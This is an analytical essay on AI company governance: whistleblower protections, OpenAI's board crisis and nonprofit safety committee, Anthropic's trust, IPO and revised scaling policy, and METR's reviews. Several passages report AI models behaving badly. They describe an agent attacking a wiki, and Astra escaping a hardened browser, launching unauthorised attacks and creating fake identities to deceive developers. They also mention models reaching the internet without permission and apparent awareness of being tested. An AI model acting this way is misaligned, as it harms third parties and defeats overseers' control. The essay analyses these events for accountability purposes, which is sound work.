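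A company that says only that it has a policy leaves out most of what an employee needs to know, such as who investigates a report, how long that takes and whether contractors can use the channel. Because OpenAI has published its rules, outsiders can examine them, but they still can't tell whether the rules work. According to AIWI, none of the six companies publishes how many reports it receives, how many it resolves, or how many people leave after making one. Companies could publish these figures without revealing trade secrets. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies that AIWI cites, 54% published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

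Employees may not trust their companies' internal reporting channels. One person in AIWI's anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using them, and another was uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. A former insider said managers were automatically told who had taken training on the subject. AIWI campaigns on this issue and gives no sample size, so these comments can't show how common the distrust is. A company that believes its employees do trust its channels could publish its own staff survey.

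### Whether disclosures change anything

A sceptic could argue that protecting a few more insiders may not do much, because hundreds have warned the public since 2024 without slowing AI development. Companies have kept releasing more capable models after open letters, resignations and anonymous accounts in the press.

But slowing a whole industry is a lot to expect of a whistleblower. Most whistleblower laws aim to expose particular wrongs so that someone can correct them, and AI staff have sometimes achieved that. OpenAI withdrew its threat to former employees' shares within a week of the press exposing it, and later published its whistleblowing policy. General warnings about extinction have a weaker record, partly because they don't identify anything an official could order a company to fix.

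The industry may also have had too few useful disclosures. Koch and two co-authors cite an OpenAI agent's attack on a German-language wiki. The company kept the attack quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Some people inside OpenAI presumably knew, and a report from one of them might have led to better controls sooner, but no law clearly protected such a report.

Another reply is that whistleblowers deter misconduct before it happens. An executive who expects staff to talk may never propose skipping a test, and the press will have nothing to report when the test goes ahead. Dyck and colleagues similarly acknowledge that they could not observe frauds that never happened or that a board stopped early.

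This reply is plausible, but anyone could use it to defend a useless law. Researchers can sometimes find evidence of deterrence, as Johnson's study of workplace-safety press releases did. A similar test of SB 53 would be difficult because the law covers only a few companies, and their models, rivals and regulators all changed in the same year.

Whistleblowing is most likely to deter executives when an employee can report a clear breach to someone who can punish it. SB 53 gives executives reason to worry if they plan to mislead the public about their safety framework. They have much less reason to worry about a release that is dangerous but lawful, because the attorney general may be unable to act on a report and the law does not protect an employee who goes to the press.

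From January 2027, California's attorney general must send the legislature an annual anonymised summary of the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed under SB 53. If the first summary lists few reports, companies may say their staff have little to report. Stubben and Welch's research suggests that legislators should also ask how many employees know the channel exists and would trust it.

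## Boards and written safety policies at OpenAI and Anthropic

An employee who warns the board about a dangerous model needs directors able and willing to stop its release. OpenAI and Anthropic both designed unusual boards with this in mind. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. The people who run the nonprofit and the trust don't need votes or airtime, so they may be less tempted than politicians to make symbolic gestures. But they rely on executives for information, and on staff and investors who could lose a lot of money if a board slowed the company down.

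### The dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control. The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors, and OpenAI advised investors to think of their investment almost as a donation. The board could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

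On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, lost his position as board chair and resigned from the company.

By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to both men and to any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Investors also pressed for Altman's return, and the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday the board gave in, and three of the four directors who had voted against Altman lost their seats.

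OpenAI's board could legally choose a chief executive but couldn't make anyone work for its choice. Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave credible, because Microsoft had the money, the computers and the rights to OpenAI's technology that they would need to continue their work there. The board also weakened its position by not explaining its decision, which left employees with little reason to side with it against their own financial interest.

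Altman's dismissal is an imperfect test of whether a board can put safety first. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had withheld information from the board and given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. If she is right, the directors lacked reliable information as well as support.

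### What two attorneys general required

The crisis started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but in May 2025 the company announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California.

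The two attorneys general drew their power from charity law. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits registered there, and OpenAI's stated beneficiaries are all of humanity. OpenAI wanted both officials to agree not to oppose the new structure, partly because SoftBank, a large investor, had made some of its funding conditional on the restructuring. The attorneys general could therefore obstruct a deal the company badly wanted, a power that members of Congress writing letters to OpenAI have lacked.

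They announced their terms in October 2025. California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware announcement include the following:

- The nonprofit appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all the company's board meetings.
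- The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to changes in the company's control or mission. Bonta can hire experts to review them at OpenAI's expense.
- Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

This agreement is closer to binding action than anything the White House obtained from OpenAI. Some of the duties are precise, Bonta's office can check compliance, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. Neither side can end the agreement alone. It doesn't list penalties, but a judge could order OpenAI to comply. An outside official therefore wrote some of the rules for OpenAI's internal governance, and the board's current powers are partly a result of public accountability.

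Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the first plan, called the clause on the mission "a critical foundational requirement". But Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed within five days, so it hardly weakens his argument.

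The terms also have gaps. The committee may halt a release but is not required to. The nonprofit's control lasts only as long as it keeps a special class of shares, and its board can give them up. Bonta would get notice of a change in control, but the memorandum does not give him an explicit veto.

The nonprofit's board also shares most of its members with the company board it oversees. When the new structure took effect, every nonprofit director except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was also a director of the company. California requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their duty to the mission, but the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

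Both states gave OpenAI a year to separate the boards slightly further. Delaware wanted at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, who did not serve on the company's board. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has since appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, to its board and the committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he and Kolter seem to meet Delaware's condition. He may not meet California's, which asked for a "current" director. That could mean someone who was already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025, before he joined.

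Christiano's appointment still gives the committee someone who can question the company's researchers on technical details. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. He also advises the federal centre that tests AI models, though he has promised to stay out of its model evaluations and anything concerning OpenAI.

### What the committee did in 2026

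UNB reports that Kolter has said the agreements confirm his committee's authority to delay or block releases. In 2025 he declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever used that authority, because its proceedings are confidential.

The committee is not known to have used that authority in 2026 either, though OpenAI twice paused training and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a long account of how the company delayed GPT-6 Astra and prepared it for release, does not mention the committee. Saachi Jain, an employee, gave the reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee insisted on these decisions, approved them or heard about them afterwards, so they can't credit it with the decisions or conclude that it was useless.

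The influence of OpenAI's written policy, the Preparedness Framework, is clearer, because it required the delay to Astra. The policy defines a "Critical" cybersecurity risk partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer running it. The definition was specific enough that OpenAI could hardly have denied that Astra met it.

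The framework was less specific about when the delay could end. OpenAI decided on 1 September that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and released Astra two days later. It called Astra its "most aligned model to date". In simulated hacking tests with tempting shortcuts, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

Four weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in the institute's simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. According to Jackson, the model created fake identities to deceive software developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. The institute and OpenAI used different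 tests, so both results can be correct. But OpenAI had relied mainly on its own results when it decided the model was ready.

A committee also needs staff who will bring it bad news. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed. The agreement with California protects the committee's authority but doesn't specify how many people must test models for it.

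### Anthropic's trust and the stock market listing

Anthropic's founders, several of whom had left OpenAI, chose a different structure. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no Anthropic shares and choose their own successors. The trust holds special shares that let it elect some of the directors, and that number was due to grow to a majority over time. The trust does not approve individual models, but Anthropic says it advises the board and executives on reducing the risks of AI.

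From the start, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without its consent, so the trust depended on the other shareholders to keep those powers. Anthropic called this provision a failsafe in case the arrangement worked badly.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 clarified who those shareholders are. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the company's filing created five classes of shares and offered only one to the public. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the seven founders together hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while the trust elects most of the board. New investors can't take control or elect a board that would abandon the company's mission for profit.

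But the founders can overrule the trust if employees who own shares vote with them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the prominent AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the trust to take over only once enough of them have left. He also thinks the trust looks competent at governance but not very focused on AI safety. The trust is therefore better protected against outside investors than against the insiders whose judgement it might need to question. A similar alliance of founders and staff defeated OpenAI's board in 2023.

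The listing did create a new way to hold Anthropic accountable. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose if they own 2% of its shares or, once it is listed, shares worth $2 million. At a valuation near $2 trillion, 2% would have cost about $40 billion, so a small fund can now bring a suit that only a few huge investors could have brought before. But judges give directors a lot of freedom to balance profit against purpose, so such a suit might well fail.

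Financial pressure may matter more to directors than the threat of a lawsuit, and it can influence them even without an investor vote. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private share sale. But Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, nearly seven times as much, and the company will need a lot of revenue from Claude to meet them. Suppliers such as Broadcom and Google also bought shares, so a long pause would hurt them as both sellers and owners.

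### The pause Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. It set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. Version 3.0 ended that commitment in February 2026.

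| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards not ready | Pause development and deployment | No general promise to pause |
| Strongest safeguards | A condition for more capable models | Partly recommendations for the whole industry |
| Plans for better safeguards | Set by the capability levels | A published "Frontier Safety Roadmap" |
| Evidence | Assessments of particular models | Regular risk reports, with rules for outside review |

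Time magazine reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The leaders could therefore avoid a delay by deciding that either condition was not met.

Anthropic's main reason was that its competitors had not made matching commitments. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, the company argued that falling behind them would itself be bad for safety. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

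Critics called the change a broken promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by someone at Anthropic, replies that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors did not make similar commitments. It also accepts that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. In the comments, one reader wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that he should hold the company to it.

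Both accounts are probably accurate. The text allowed revision, but staff described it as a firm commitment, and people may have joined the company, invested in it or opposed regulation because they believed the staff. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider such commitments worthless.

Anthropic's argument has some force, since a pause by one developer could leave the world no safer. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A promise to pause is most useful when competition makes pausing difficult, and Anthropic withdrew its promise in those circumstances. The honest course in 2023 was to make the promise conditional in the main text, though it would then have impressed fewer people.

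No one outside Anthropic could prevent the change. Under the earlier versions, the board approved revisions after consulting the trust, which could replace directors but could not veto a new policy. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it lets companies weaken their frameworks if they publish a justification. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps create novel weapons among the revisions since the previous report. The new thresholds may be better, but thresholds constrain a company less if it can change them before reaching them.

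### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The February revision did give outsiders more to examine. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes long reports on the risks from its models and lets METR review parts of them. The first of these reviews, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low.

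The second report, published in August 2026, was 186 pages long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary mainly for cybersecurity readers, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their makers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the software that guards against chemical and biological misuse. A company interested only in its image would probably not have disclosed the gap.

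Anthropic made three main arguments that misalignment posed little risk. It said its models were unlikely to be very good at causing harm secretly and unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. It also said that if they did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version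 also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows why the reason for a low risk estimate matters. Suppose a company estimates a 5% chance that its model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 10% chance that a capable model would try, and a 20% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.1%. A reviewer who distrusts the evidence on alignment and safeguards might change the last two figures to 50% and 80%, which gives 2%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the company's estimate rises to 1% and the reviewer's to 20%. Limited capability does provide reassurance, but less of it as Anthropic's models improve.

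Readers could learn this because Anthropic did not use its right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say they did not change any conclusions during the company's publication review. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge the company's argument better than the facts behind it.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff had begun using its internal systems with almost the same permissions as its own risk team, according to a Japanese-language report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Three weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk had been low in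 July. It also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

However, a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to redact information that could help competitors move faster. That is a plausible reason, and METR could at least report the redactions and list the important topics they covered. But outsiders still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself said had several plausible interpretations.

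*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR is small, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, and METR has no power to give Anthropic orders. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. They are less convincing as evidence that its reviews are worthless, since METR has twice published criticism that a captured reviewer would have softened.

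Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a more basic problem is the lack of settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Auditors can check a company's accounts because people broadly agree on what profit is, but an AI evaluator with perfect access might still be unable to tell whether a model is safe. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of the underlying evidence so that other researchers can debate it.

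### Companies that held back at a cost

Both companies have sometimes given up revenue when no one outside required it. In the summer of 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Anthropic chose not to release an early version of Claude, partly because it feared starting a race. ChatGPT then became the product most people associated with AI, and Anthropic spent years catching up.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra just before its annual developer conference. Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. But he also points to signs that investors were reacting badly to news about unsafe models, so the cancellation may have protected OpenAI's reputation as well as costing it sales.

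Anthropic's delay of its next model is harder to explain as publicity. According to Mowshowitz, the company indicated in its October filing that it would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. It also claimed that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up its own research. A month later, days after selling shares to the public, it postponed training the next model anyway, though investors would have been happier with an announcement of faster progress.

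Anthropic had released new models three weeks earlier, so a delay of a few weeks may still do it little harm if it uses its computers for other work in the meantime. Amodei was also campaigning for an industry-wide slowdown, and a delay at his own company makes the campaign more credible. It isn't clear whether the trust or the board had any part in the decision. The company can start training whenever it decides its concerns are resolved.

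### The proposals to limit capability

The two companies have also begun to discuss limits that would apply to all AI developers. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on how far their models may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers would raise the limit in stages, each time after showing they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

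Such an agreement would address the argument Anthropic used in February. Suppose, with invented figures, that a three-month delay costs a company $6 billion if its rivals carry on and $1 billion if they also wait, and that its directors value the added safety at $3 billion. The company will wait only if its rivals do. If every company reasons this way, all would accept a joint delay, but none will delay first. Each also needs a way to check that the others are keeping to the deal.

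OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure. It shows how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* words and the model gave each word that actually appeared a probability *p*, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln *p* over all the words).

If a model gives the three words of a short text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can calculate its perplexity in the same way, which makes the measure attractive for an agreement between rivals.

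Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. This last objection is serious because OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission during training, and both companies slowed reinforcement learning after their models broke into outside systems.

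Kaplan's published figures are a small step towards making the idea testable. So far, the proposal has a possible measure but no agreed limit, inspector or penalty. Antitrust law may also be an obstacle. Altman and Brockman get credit for responsibility as soon as they make the proposal, but they would have to give something up only if their rivals accepted it.

### Whether internal governance avoids display

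Politicians perform for voters and the press, and companies also have audiences, including investors, customers, regulators and the researchers they want to hire. Investors can reward an announcement much as voters may reward a speech. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, found that share prices tended to rise when American companies announced pay plans that tied executives' rewards to long-term performance, even when the companies did not go on to use them.

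AI companies have similar incentives. Announcing a trust or a promise to pause attracts cautious researchers and reassures regulators immediately, years before anyone knows whether it will hold back a release. Companies can also change their message to suit the audience. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's filing played down both the danger of its technology and the company's willingness to pay for safety, to sound more like a normal business. Only weeks earlier, Amodei had given the public much starker warnings.

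People inside a company can stop a model the same day, which a hearing can't do. OpenAI's committee can halt a release without passing a law or winning a lawsuit. But if the committee works in secret, outsiders can't tell whether it is strict or idle, and the company can benefit from having it either way.

The table shows who could prevent each company from reversing a cautious decision.

| Change of mind | Who could stop OpenAI | Who could stop Anthropic |
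|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model despite worrying tests | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | The board, most of which the trust elects |
| Weakening the safety framework | Probably the same committee | The board |
| Removing the nonprofit's or the trust's control | The nonprofit's board; California gets notice and could go to court | The founders, or employees who refuse to vote with them |
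| Restarting paused training | The same committee, if it learns in time | The board, if it learns in time |
| Ending an evaluator's access | No outsider | No outsider |

Governments can intervene in some of these cases, as the Commerce Department did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Otherwise, California's agreement with OpenAI is the only arrangement in the table that lets a named outside official enforce a company's internal structure in court. Bonta isn't known to have used this power, even when he sued OpenAI in November. But his office can ask at its quarterly meetings whether the Safety and Security Committee approved Astra's release, and what it knew about the tests at the time.
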